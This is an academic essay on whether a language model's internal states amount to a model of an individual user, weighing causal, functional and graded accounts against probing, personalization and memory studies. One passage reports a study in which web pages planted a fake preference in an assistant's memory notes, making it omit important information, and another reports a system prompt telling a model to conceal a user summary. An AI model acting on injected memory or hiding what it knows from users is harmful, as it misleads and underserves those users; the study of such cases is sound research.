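On the causal view, each state is a model of the woman whose messages produced it. This distinguishes Ana's state from Bea's even though their messages were identical and the states match, which the descriptive view could not do. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell, has the same structure. People on two planets have matching beliefs about "water", but they refer to different liquids because different liquids fill their lakes.

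Evans's steel balls do not count against this view. His observer had both balls in one memory, whereas each run of the network has only one user, the person supplying its input. The problem would arise if Ana and Bea shared an account and the memory store pooled what they wrote without recording who wrote it. A line such as "wants advice about night shifts" would then have come from both women, and nothing in the store would make it about one of them.

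Some serving software saves the key-value cache for a stretch of text and reuses it when another conversation opens with the same text. Suppose Ana writes first, and Bea later opens with an identical message, which retrieves the cache that Ana's message produced. If a state is a model of whoever first caused it, Bea's assistant begins with a model of Ana. That seems wrong, because Bea's words retrieved the cache, and different words from her would have retrieved something else. A defender of the causal view can reasonably reply that a state is about the person it depends on in the present conversation, regardless of who first caused the software to compute it. But then tracing a state back to its earliest source is not always the right test.

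No probe could distinguish Ana's state from Bea's, and a researcher would need the logs to know whose was whose. Patching one state into the other woman's conversation would change nothing, so specificity fails too. On the causal view, both states still count as individual models. They would count even if each woman had typed only "hi", provided that the network collected even that as coming from one person. The causal view gives a good account of whom a state is about, but it sets a very low standard for calling that state a model.

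## The functional view: a state models a person only if the system uses it that way

On the functional view, the information an assistant has from Ana is a model of her only if the assistant can use it as one, for instance to predict what she will say or to decide how to answer her. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to having a map of Toronto. Someone has access to what the map shows if they can find their way by it, but not if they can only use it to mop up spilled milk. This view sets a higher standard than the causal view, because if Ana has typed only "hi", the assistant has very little to use.

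### Why correlation is not enough

A probe finds correlations, and correlation is symmetrical. If an activation carries information about Ana's job, her job carries as much information about the activation, but nobody would say her job represents the activation. Correlations are also common. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists think about representation, notes that green leaves carry information about past sunlight.

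The review sorts these ideas into three levels: information, usable and used. At the information level, a state represents anything it carries information about. The usable level adds that the information must be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could read. Signals from the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process them further before that information is easy to read. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to read from a rat's brain activity but not help the rat find cheese. At the used level, the state must affect what the system does. Area MT of the visual cortex qualifies because interfering with it changes monkeys' judgments about which way a field of dots is moving.

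Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits different research, but the choice of level matters in Ana's case. They mention that recordings of someone's brain activity could serve as a login signature, regardless of what that activity does for the brain. Similarly, a researcher's probe might pick Ana out of a thousand users by a trace of her unusual punctuation, even if that trace never affects a reply. It would be odd to say that the assistant could recognise Ana just because the researcher could.

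### Information, use and the possibility of error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns the functional idea into tests. It defines a task as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The network computes an activation for each input, and later layers turn that activation into an output. Harding gives three criteria for the activations to represent a property: they carry information about the property, the network uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

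The information criterion uses a standard measure:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before seeing the activation, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss on new inputs cannot be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), so subtracting that loss from *H*(*Z*) gives a minimum for the information the activations carry about *Z*. If half of all users want blunt answers, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits. This information is a property of the activations across many inputs. A single activation has none by itself because nothing varies, so nobody could establish from Ana's conversation alone that a state carries information about her.

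To test for use, researchers remove the information and see whether the output gets worse. They do not know how the later layers read an activation, so Harding lets probes stand in for those layers, preferably small, linear ones. A suitable intervention *a* must make every successful probe *g* of this kind less certain about *Z*:

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*(*h*(*s*)))

The intervention must also leave the results of probes for other properties almost unchanged, and the output must get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the intervention has damaged something else. Likewise, removing the information that Ana wants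 bluntness should make the assistant about as likely to be blunt as not, without changing unrelated behavior such as the language it replies in.

The test for misrepresentation instead moves the probes' readings towards the truth. If this improves the output in the expected way, the activation was misrepresenting *Z*. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Correcting that reading should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. An activation that carries no information about parts of speech would not represent them at all, so it would not misrepresent them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate this criterion as a patching test. For example, patching "nurse" into a conversation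 with a teacher should make the model more likely to treat the teacher as a nurse.

On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. None of these conditions requires that the state could be wrong about the feature. Yetman holds that the four conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary.

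Both accounts draw on Nicholas Shea, who explains representation through internal states that have exploitable relations to the world and help a system perform a task. Shea and Harding expect correct representation to help explain success, and misrepresentation to help explain failure. Yetman objects that a driver who holds a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else. These cases show that a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. But Yetman has to use the idea of an incorrect map to describe them, and Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible.

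Yetman also does not tie representation to one task, since a map of Toronto should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other. This is a good reason to expect a model of Ana to affect more than advice about night shifts. His account covers objects as well as properties, so the represented feature could be Ana herself. The assistant would then need robust Ana-related behaviour, and that behaviour should change if another nurse of her age took her place.

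### Misrepresenting Ana or representing Bea

Suppose the assistant's state represents its user as wanting reassurance and planning to stay in Leeds. The state could be a bad model of Ana or a good model of Bea, and correlation alone doesn't determine which. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem with a brain area that responds to faces. They suppose it responds the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If only correlation matters, the area correctly represents "a face or something like a face" and never makes a mistake. Its response to an outlet is an error if its job is to identify other people.

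The assistant's task can also determine whom a state models. If the assistant is advising Ana, changing the state to match the facts about her more closely should improve the advice, so by Harding's test the state misrepresents her. But if Ana has asked how to comfort Bea, the same content is correct about Bea, and the same change would make the advice worse.

When Ana pastes in Bea's message and writes nothing herself, the resulting state is a model of Bea on the causal view. On the functional view, it is a bad model of Ana, because the assistant uses it to answer her. The functional view seems to explain the error better, since Ana is the one who gets an unsuitable reply.

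But nobody trained the assistant to advise Ana in particular. Training rewarded it for helping whoever was writing, and its task concerns Ana only because she is writing now. The functional view therefore can't explain whom the state is about without including her connection to the conversation.

An unsuitable reply can also come from a correct state. Someone wearing prism glasses, which shift what they see, may reach to one side of a cup even though their visual system has preserved its location. Baker and colleagues call this misuse. An assistant might likewise represent both women's wishes correctly but use Bea's when it answers Ana, in which case correcting what it represents about either woman would not help.

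### Why "34-year-old nurse" passes the tests

Suppose a probe can read "34-year-old nurse" from the assistant's activations, and removing that information makes its advice about night shifts worse. The state then meets the information and use criteria. It also meets the error criterion, since the assistant could mistake a teacher for a nurse. But Bea's state passes all three tests just as easily, so passing them does not make the state a model of either woman. Similarly, according to Baker and colleagues, activity in the brain's fusiform face area reveals whether someone is looking at a face, but activity in another region reveals more readily whose face it is.

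Changing the property to "is Ana" does not solve the problem. If she is the only 34-year-old nurse in the test conversations, a probe for 34-year-old nurses is also a perfect probe for Ana, and removing one piece of information removes the other. Harding accepts that when researchers cannot separate two correlated properties, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. One remedy she mentions is to test on inputs where the properties come apart, which here means including Bea. If *G* is the group profile, the information criterion becomes:

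*I*(*Z*; *h* | *G*) > 0

The activations must help predict *Z*, such as whether a user wants bluntness, among people with the same profile. To test whether the system uses this information, researchers would then take two users with the same profile, Ana and Bea, remove from the activations what distinguishes Ana from Bea, keep the profile intact, and check whether the replies to Ana get worse.

Leaving out difficult cases can easily mislead researchers. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that only correlated with truth in the original data. A probe for Ana could fail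 in the same way when Bea appears.

### Beliefs about Ana

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating an internal state as a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. These standards can be adapted to Ana as follows.

| Standard | What it requires of beliefs | What it would mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | They are mostly true where the model should know the answer. | The assistant is mostly right about what she has plainly told it. |
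| Coherence | They fit together and survive rewording. | If it thinks she will probably emigrate, it doesn't also think she will probably stay in Leeds. |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects. | One method can read its beliefs about her job, mood and plans. |
| Use | The model relies on them to produce its output. | Changing its belief about her plans changes its advice. |

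The accuracy standard allows mistakes about Ana. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. Uniformity is partly for the researchers' convenience. There is also some evidence against it, because the direction that encodes truth seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

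They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, because anything that can mark a claim as true can also mark a false claim as true. That is reasonable when it is clear what the claim is about. But "wants reassurance" is a mistake only if it is about Ana, which is the point in dispute. A stereotype of nurses could also meet all four standards in her conversation, so the comparison with Bea is still necessary.

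### Judging by behaviour alone

Interpretationists hold that a system can have beliefs without any identifiable internal state for each one. Wilder, in a blog post on the psychology of language models, summarises Daniel Dennett's version, in which something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a fairly rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its purposes and information. Wilder adds that predictability is not enough without some standard of rationality, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs could explain any behaviour.

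On this view, the assistant models Ana if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does. If we assume it thinks she wants bluntness and is leaving the country, we would expect it to skip the comforting introduction, warn her against a two-year lease and suggest shifts that leave time for interviews. If it does all this, and we could not have predicted it by assuming only beliefs about nurses in general, we have good reason to say that it models her. It is less clear what holds these beliefs. Wilder asks whether it is the network alone, the network with its instructions, or the network with the whole conversation. For a user like Ana, only the last has the necessary information.

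However, behaviour can mislead us about whether a system has a model. In Yetman's example, Maha reaches her children's school by a route she has never driven before. She may have a map, or she may just have taken every right turn. An assistant that is blunt with everyone would suit Ana by luck. Comparing its replies to Ana with its replies to Bea would reveal this, but the same comparison would not reveal that an assistant had memorised a suitable reply to every message from each woman.

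### Would a lookup table count?

A lookup table pairs each input with a ready-made output. Yetman acknowledges that such a table can reproduce any finite pattern of behaviour, so critics can object that a functional standard is too easy to meet. This objection is serious for interpretationists, whose only evidence is behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gets a network's outputs right from one that also matches its internal steps. Only the second kind could be used to distinguish the table from a network that works out its replies.

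Criteria that require an internal state do better. If a table pairs Ana's possible messages with replies, changing one entry changes one reply. Yetman contrasts such a table with Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers retrained it without a quarter of the game tree, and 99.98% of its moves were still legal when tested on the full tree. Others changed its activations to represent one tile as the opposite colour, and its next moves fitted the altered board. If the assistant has a comparable model of Ana, switching "leaving" to "staying" should change its advice about shifts, leases and pensions together.

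A table organised by person is a harder case. Suppose software keeps a row for Ana, with columns for her job, preferred tone and plans, and consults it whenever it writes to her. Changing one cell could affect many replies, so the row may well pass the functional test. It seems best to accept that the row, used in this way, is a simple model of Ana. Yetman similarly concedes that when a table sorts unfamiliar inputs into buckets by resemblance, the buckets are plausibly representations, though a bucket of people who resemble Ana is only a group profile.

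### Accurate information that goes unused

Suppose Ana mentions she is allergic to penicillin and then asks only about work shifts. The assistant's state records the allergy correctly, but no reply depends on it. It would be strange to say the allergy becomes part of its model of her only when she falls ill.

Baker and colleagues see this as a weakness in the used level. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound cannot do anything with it yet, but it may become useful as they learn the language. A better requirement is that the assistant would use the information in suitable circumstances. Researchers could ask the assistant about antibiotics, remove the information about the allergy and see whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the network may have a second copy of the information. Yetman suggests rerunning the model on the same input to test each copy separately. Researchers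 could also remove both copies together.

If no question could ever make the assistant use the trace of Ana's punctuation, the trace is better described as evidence about Ana that a researcher could use to build a model of her. It differs from an unread diary, which is arguably still about its subject, because people write diaries in a language they can read, and the assistant has no way to read this trace.

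Most information falls between these cases. The allergy matters to a few questions, while the wish for bluntness matters to nearly all. Harding lets the threshold for representation depend on what researchers want to explain, so the functional view may not give a sharp point at which usable facts about Ana become a model of her.

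## The graded view, and why personalization is not enough

If there is no sharp line between having usable facts about Ana and having a model of her, whether an assistant has such a model may not be a yes-or-no question. On the graded view, it can have more or less of one, and no single criterion is strictly necessary. This could mean that modelling an individual is a matter of degree on a single scale, like temperature. Or modelling might be a cluster of different properties that tend to occur together, like the symptoms of an illness, in which case having only some of them would not place a state partway along a single scale.

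### A scale from type to individual

*A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes* (Fiske and Neuberg, 1990) proposes a scale of this kind for how people form impressions of each other. Fiske and Neuberg argued that these processes differ only in degree, according to how much they draw on someone's particular attributes. At one end, a stranger who meets Ana thinks "nurse" and reacts to her as he does to nurses in general. If she doesn't fit the category and he cares enough to pay attention, he may try a narrower one, such as nurses who want to leave. At the other end, he builds his impression from her attributes one by one, and "nurse" is just one of them.

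Some of the evidence came from *Category-based and attribute-based reactions to others* (Fiske, Neuberg and colleagues, 1987). Volunteers rated how likable they found various occupations and traits, and later rated people described by an occupation and several traits. Their ratings of these people seemed to depend relatively more on the occupation when the traits suited it, and more on the traits when they didn't. In a second experiment, volunteers thought aloud, and some did something in between, such as inventing a new category for the person.

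Later results are less favourable. *Re-examining dominance of categories in impression formation* (Monroe, Koenig and colleagues, 2018) found no support for two of the theory's premises: that categories generally outweigh other information, and that the balance depends largely on how well the person fits the category. *Measuring the Impact of Multiple Social Cues to Advance Theory* (Klein and Sherman, 2024) questioned the assumption that using a category more means using everything else less. A single rating can't test this, because a stereotyped judgment of Ana could come from relying more on "nurse" or less on what she said. Klein and Sherman estimated the two influences separately while 593 people classified faces by sex or by expression. In the sex task, people who relied more on signs of sex also relied more on expression (a correlation of 0.64). In the expression task, there was no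 clear relationship. The results are preliminary, and a smile reveals little about who someone is. But if the two influences can rise together, a single scale from type to individual is the wrong model. A network's state could likewise contain both a strong stereotype of nurses and a lot of detail about Ana.

The natural scale for specificity is the number of bits a state carries beyond the group profile, and for persistence it is the number of turns or weeks the information lasts. There is no obvious way to say how many extra weeks make up for a missing bit, so the four criteria can't all measure one quantity.

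### Two kinds of cluster

In a passage quoted in *Family Games*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games and ball games all have in common. He finds only overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and gait that relatives share in different combinations.

The philosopher Berys Gaut made this idea more precise for the concept of art. *The Disjunctive Theory of Art* (Longworth and Scarantino, 2010) sets out his four conditions for a cluster concept: meeting all the criteria is enough for the concept to apply, meeting some smaller sets of them is also enough, no single criterion is necessary, and at least one must be met. For a model of an individual, the criteria would be specificity, persistence, updating and causal use.

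Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, described a different sort of cluster. He argued that when we use a kind to explain and predict, the causal structure of the world determines which properties belong to it, and we have to discover them. His favourite example was biological species: robins share a song, a colour and a way of nesting because common causes, such as inheritance, keep those traits together. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomed the theory but pointed out that Wittgenstein had deliberately contrasted words like "game" with the names of species. We can learn what "individual model" covers by studying how people use the phrase if it works like "game", but we need experiments if it works like "robin".

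To find out whether the criteria cluster in Boyd's sense, researchers could score many internal states on each criterion and see whether states that score well on one tend to score well on the others. They would then need to find what causes the clustering. If training a network only to tell similar users apart also made its states last longer and update better, that would suggest that one mechanism supports all three. If improving a state's score on one criterion never affected its scores on the others, "individual model" would be a convenient label for four separate properties.

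Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, provide some evidence on two abilities close to these criteria, remembering preferences and using them. They gave 16 systems conversations containing 1,000 preferences of invented users and tested each preference twice, once by asking about it directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and once by presenting a situation where it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. When users had stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash each recalled about 99% of them, but GPT-4o acted on only 38% of those it recalled and Gemini on 72%. Recall and use are therefore different abilities, though they may still tend to go together. Adding the memory system Mem0 to GPT-4o-mini raised average recall from 35% to 60%, and the share of recalled preferences it acted on from 16% to 55%. Both improved with this one change, which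 is weak evidence that they have a common cause.

### Five cases

| Case | Specificity | Persistence | Updating | Causal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recommender's learned vector for Ana's account | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A system prompt saying "the user is vegetarian" | Slight | While the line stays | No | Yes, often too much |
| A chatbot's guess at gender from the topic | No | Within a conversation | Partly | Possible |
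| A model's knowledge of Halle Berry | Yes | Yes | Not in the weights | Yes, when she is the subject |
| An assistant with a year of notes on Ana | Yes | Yes, if notes count | Partly | Partly |

**The recommender.** Online shops often represent each account as a vector learned from its history. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, argue that such a vector is roughly a mixture:

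*u* ≈ *w₁d₁* + *w₂d₂* + …

Each *d* is the average vector for a type of behaviour that many people share, such as that of dog lovers or new parents, and each *w* is that type's share of this user's behaviour. A user's mix of these common types may still be rare. In the synthetic data, each user had between two and six of 75 types, which allows about 220 million combinations, or up to 27.7 bits, before counting the weights. That is ample to make a vector specific to Ana, provided that she doesn't share her account with a flatmate. But a shop can't show that a vector is specific to her by using it to predict demographics. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites work that inferred users' gender from their ratings, and vectors could support that inference even if Ana's and Bea's were identical. One of the tests in *Learning Representations of Social Media Users* (Benton, 2018), predicting which hashtags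 people will use, comes closer to showing specificity.

The vector also persists. *POLAR* (2026) describes stable user vectors as standard in personalization. Updating is weaker. If the vector *u* is a plain average over *n* purchases, a new purchase with vector *f* changes it by

(*f* − *u*) / (*n* + 1)

After 55 purchases, the next one moves the vector 1/56 of the way towards the new item, whether Ana buys socks or a suitcase for emigrating. The vector moves in the right direction, but the size of the step depends on how many items she has already bought, not on how much the purchase reveals about her. Causal use is clear, since the shop uses the vector to select products. So a shop may have a better individual model of Ana than a chatbot does, though it is a narrow model that doesn't help with her night shifts.

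If one person in twenty is vegetarian, a line saying that Ana is vegetarian adds about 4.3 bits of information, which might distinguish her from Bea but not from hundreds of millions of others. The line lasts as long as the software keeps supplying it, but it does not update. If Ana mentions eating a bacon sandwich, the network may take that into account in the current conversation, but the next one starts from the same line. The line's causal effect on the network's answers is strong, perhaps too strong. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of situations in which a stored preference should guide one answer and not the other. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and gave two appropriate answers in at most 18%. An assistant like that might plan a vegetarian menu when Ana is cooking for her steak-loving brother. It would be treating the line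 as a rule for output, whereas a model of Ana should take account of whom she is cooking for.

**The gender guess** fails on specificity, since anyone who raised the topic would get the same guess. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the guess can persist within a conversation and affect answers. Saying "I'm a man" would presumably correct it, but subtler evidence may be less effective, since *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that models did worse on preferences that went against stereotypes.

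A model trained on the web has plenty of information that is true only of Halle Berry. This information is in the weights, so it is available in every conversation, and the model relies on it when people ask about her. A news story in the context can correct an answer about her, but it does not change the weights.

A year of conversations could easily supply enough detail to single Ana out. People disagree about whether the notes from those conversations are part of a model of her, but the content of the notes reaches each new conversation.

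Updating depends on the assistant writing good notes. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that GLM-5.3 Flash saved a note about wanting brevity in 45% of the control conversations, where the user had only asked for a two-line summary. That is too large an update from one request. Notes can affect answers even when they contain no request. In the same study, a note describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers made three models leave out critical information more often, by 7 to 12 percentage points.

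It is less clear that notes help a model predict the person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users compared replies based on their own stored memories. Automatic judges given the same memories predicted the users' choices little better than always picking the more common answer.

### Tailored output and individual models

Personalization is any tailoring of output to a user, and the table shows that it can occur without an individual model. The gender guess can change a reply to Ana, but it would change a reply to Bea in the same way. The line about vegetarians tailors every menu, though it contains very little information about anyone.

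An assistant can personalize its answers using information that did not come from the user. In *Remembered as Brief*, web pages could add a preference for short answers without warnings to an assistant's notes, although the user had never expressed one. The assistant then personalized its answers to this preference, which a stranger had made up, and gave the user shorter answers that omitted important information.

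An individual model can also exist without personalization. Suppose Halle Berry asks an assistant about night shifts without giving her name. Its knowledge of her is still in the weights, but she gets the same reply as anyone else. In a more ordinary example from Feng and colleagues, an assistant learns of a user's peanut allergy from an email it is asked to polish, then later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. It can recall the allergy if asked, but doesn't use it when making the recommendation. Even the best system in their tests acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled, and systems did worst on preferences related to health and therapy.

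A system sometimes gives a reply that suits the user even though it cannot recall the user's preference. One of the systems searched past conversations for passages that shared words with the current question. When users had only hinted at a preference, it recalled 14% of preferences but passed the behavioural test on 18%. It acted on about a fifth of those it recalled, so in roughly 15% of cases it passed the behavioural test but failed the recall test. Some of these passes may be luck, and in others the system may have retrieved a passage for the picnic question that it missed for the allergy question. A suitable reply is therefore weak evidence of a model unless researchers also check what produced it.

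We can know that a system personalizes its replies without knowing how it does so. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a system prompt told a model to tailor replies using a summary of past conversations and not to mention that it had the summary. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built something closer to a model of the user. Someone who has taken a new medicine for two weeks may be worried, confident or thinking of stopping, and each state calls for a different reply. Their system estimates the user's state, revises the estimate after each message and predicts how possible replies would change that state. It keeps stored facts separately. In counselling tests, it led to better long-term outcomes than comparison systems.

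In Marilynn Brewer's theory of impressions, as Klatzky and Andersen explain, "personalization" means identifying someone as an individual, while "typing" means identifying them as a member of a group. Much of what software companies call personalization is typing in Brewer's sense.

### Does anything count?

A graded account may seem to exclude nothing. A doorbell responds to Ana's finger, so it might count as modeling her slightly. Aaron Meskin raised a version of this problem against Gaut: if "made on a Thursday" is added to the criteria for art, the longer list still meets all four of Gaut's conditions. Longworth and Scarantino report that Meskin also suggested a solution, which is to admit a criterion only if it belongs to some set of criteria that is sufficient with it but not without it. This rules out "made on a Thursday", because removing it never makes a sufficient set insufficient.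 Likewise, a state that is a model of Ana would still be one if the network had formed it on a different day.

This doesn't deal with the group profile. If no criterion is necessary, as Gaut's conditions require, then for each criterion some sufficient set must leave it out. Meeting more criteria never disqualifies a state, so any three of the four must be enough. Persistence, updating and causal use would therefore suffice without specificity. But a group profile could last for weeks, change from "nurse" to "teacher" when Ana changes career, and shape all the advice she gets. On the pure cluster view, it would count as an individual model, even though the term was meant to exclude group profiles.

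The best repair is to make specificity necessary and let the other three criteria form the cluster. To count as a model of Ana, a state must then carry some information about her beyond her group profile and have at least one of the other three properties. The more of those properties it has, the better a model it is. The doorbell fails because it responds the same way to everyone who presses it. The gender guess fails however long it lasts, because it carries no information beyond the group profile. The recommender's vector meets both requirements.

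This still gives no formula for ranking the cases, and counting the "yes" cells would be a mistake. The blog post *clusters without cluster concepts* (2022) argues that the criteria in a cluster have no fixed weights, and that people appeal to one or another as a reason when they disagree about a case. Ana has reason to stress persistence if she wants to know whether a company could recognise her next year, but causal use matters more if she wants to know why she keeps getting bad advice.

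## Is there information about the person beyond their demographic group?

If a model of Ana must carry something beyond her group profile, researchers need a way to measure that something. Let *P* be the person who is writing, *G* their group profile and *H* the network's activations. The activations are specific to the person if

*I*(*H*; *P* | *G*) > 0

The left side is the number of bits the activations provide about who is writing, beyond what the profile gives. Suppose again that 200 nurses aged 34 live in Leeds and each is equally likely to be the writer. Knowing the profile leaves about 7.6 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 200). If the activations narrow the candidates to five nurses, 2.3 bits remain, so the activations provide 5.3 bits.

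The result depends on what *G* contains. If it contains only age, job and city, Ana and Bea can still differ in many ways. If researchers add preferred tone and plans to emigrate, the two can differ much less, and if the profile is so long that it fits only one person, no differences remain to test. Researchers therefore have to fix the profile before the test, and any positive result is relative to that profile.

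Taken literally, the condition is also too easy to meet. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states, and it recovers the exact text from those states. If Ana and Bea each type one sentence about the weather, the network's activations will differ unless the sentences are identical. Someone who knows who typed which sentence could then use the activations to tell them apart, even though the network may have encoded nothing about either person. A useful test has to require information that carries over from one conversation to another.

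One such test is identification. Researchers take a state from one of Ana's conversations and two states from new conversations, one Ana's and one Bea's, and try to pick the one that is also Ana's. Guessing succeeds half the time. A method with error rate *e* shows that the states carry at least

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits about which woman is writing, so a method that is right 80% of the time guarantees 0.28 bits. Researchers can also use Ana's state to predict answers she gave elsewhere, and check whether the predictions get worse when they substitute Bea's state. Or they can compare how much states vary between people with the same profile and how much they vary between one person's conversations.

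Behaviour is also evidence, because a network's answers depend on its activations. If the answers contain information specific to Ana, the activations must contain it too. But the activations may also contain information about her that the network never uses in its answers.

### Predicting a person's own answers

People in the same demographic group differ a great deal. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which several people judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between judges. Overall, two judges agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and agreement was at most 3.1 percentage points higher when they belonged to the same group.

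The remaining variation could reflect lasting differences between people or passing noise. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated the two in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that 61.2% of the remaining variance was stable. Nearly all of the stable part was tied to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. A small part was a general tendency to give high or low answers. There is therefore a lot to model about an individual, but knowing one fact about her may not help much in predicting another.

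Ahn and colleagues then tested how well language models predict these personal deviations, using 1,728 people's answers to 133 other questions. With no information about a person, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variance. Demographics raised this to 2.19%, and the person's full record from earlier surveys raised it to 4.44%. When the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the predictions never explained more than 0.036% of the variance in 10,000 attempts. The original predictions therefore contained information about the right person. The reassignment doesn't show that this information went beyond demographics, because the other person could be of a different age or sex, but the rise from 2.19% to 4.44% suggests that roughly half of it did.

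This is good evidence of specificity, but only of a small amount. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer to each question for everyone was more accurate than using the models' personal predictions. A simple regression on the same survey records explained 9.00% of the variance, about twice as much as GPT-4.1, although it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the target questions. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers reduced the amount of question-specific variation it recovered, from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71.

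Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gave a model personal information without demographics. They showed 300 people four images each, either inkblots or abstract art, and asked what objects, concepts and feeling each image brought to mind. These answers revealed almost nothing about group membership. Models predicting a person's gender, politics or other group from them were right 46% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers then gave GPT-4o mini one person's answers to three images and had it predict that person's answers to the fourth.

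The model's predictions for different people were more alike than the people's real answers, but less alike than when it was given only a group, such as "Republican". The model may have used a little information about each person. But random answers would vary too, so the variety doesn't show that the predictions were accurate. The analyses Zhao and colleagues report measure how varied the predictions were and where they clustered, so they don't show whether the prediction for one person was closer to that person's answer than to someone else's.

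### The pull toward the group

A model that knows only someone's group may describe a typical member. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured this with 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They gave seven models each person's profile, consisting of attributes such as age, education, occupation and continent, and asked for answers to 55 survey questions tailored to that person. They defined the centre of a group as the median answer of its real members to each question, and counted a person as pulled toward the centre if

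‖model's answers − centre‖ < ‖person's answers − centre‖

where ‖ ‖ is the distance across all 55 questions. Two real members of a group provide the baseline: each is closer to the centre than the other about 50% of the time.

To check that the groups mattered, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and measured the pull again. In five models, the pull toward the real groups was stronger than in at least 95% of the shuffles for all six attributes. These models pulled between 55% (Llama-3.1-70B) and 83% (Qwen2.5-72B) of people toward the centre. The two smallest models did not pass this test for every attribute. Qwen2.5-7B still pulled 69% of people toward the centre, while Llama-3.1-8B pulled only 28%.

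The profiles also made the five models more accurate, raising the average correlation between a model's answers and the person's own by between 0.03 and 0.27 compared with giving no profile. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain this accuracy by sacrificing individuality, but the profiles contained only group attributes, so the models had no individual information to sacrifice. If a predictor has only *G*, the guess about an answer *Z* with the smallest expected squared error is the group average, *E*[*Z* | *G*]. A predictor that always gave that answer would stay near the centre and pull nearly everyone toward it, so competent prediction from a group profile should produce a strong pull. The accuracy gains show that a model can get better at predicting individuals without learning anything specific to any of them.

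The pull weakened when a conversation about careers or investments replaced the profile. On average across the seven models it fell from 66% of people to 44%, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 81% to 32%. Other language models had written the conversations from the same group profiles, so any extra personal detail was invented and had no connection to the survey respondent. The weaker pull is therefore not a sign of individuality returning. The five models also became less accurate. If the centre is 5 on a ten-point question and Ana's answer is 8, a model that answers 2 has avoided the pull but is further from Ana's answer than a model that answers 5.

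When Zhong and colleagues used 80 real conversations instead of profiles, three of the four models tested gave answers further from the group centre. Again, the check measured only distance from the centre, not closeness to the user. The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 additional statements based on each person's own survey answers, such as that the person strongly valued family, and the pull rose from 81% to 93%. This may be because such values tend to go with demographic groups, but the rise is another reason not to treat a weak pull as a measure of specificity.

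A better comparison is with a table of the most common answers among real people with the same demographics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models against such a table, giving the models only demographics. On American social attitudes, the best model only matched the table, at 59% accuracy. On values across 63 countries, all four models did worse than the table, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

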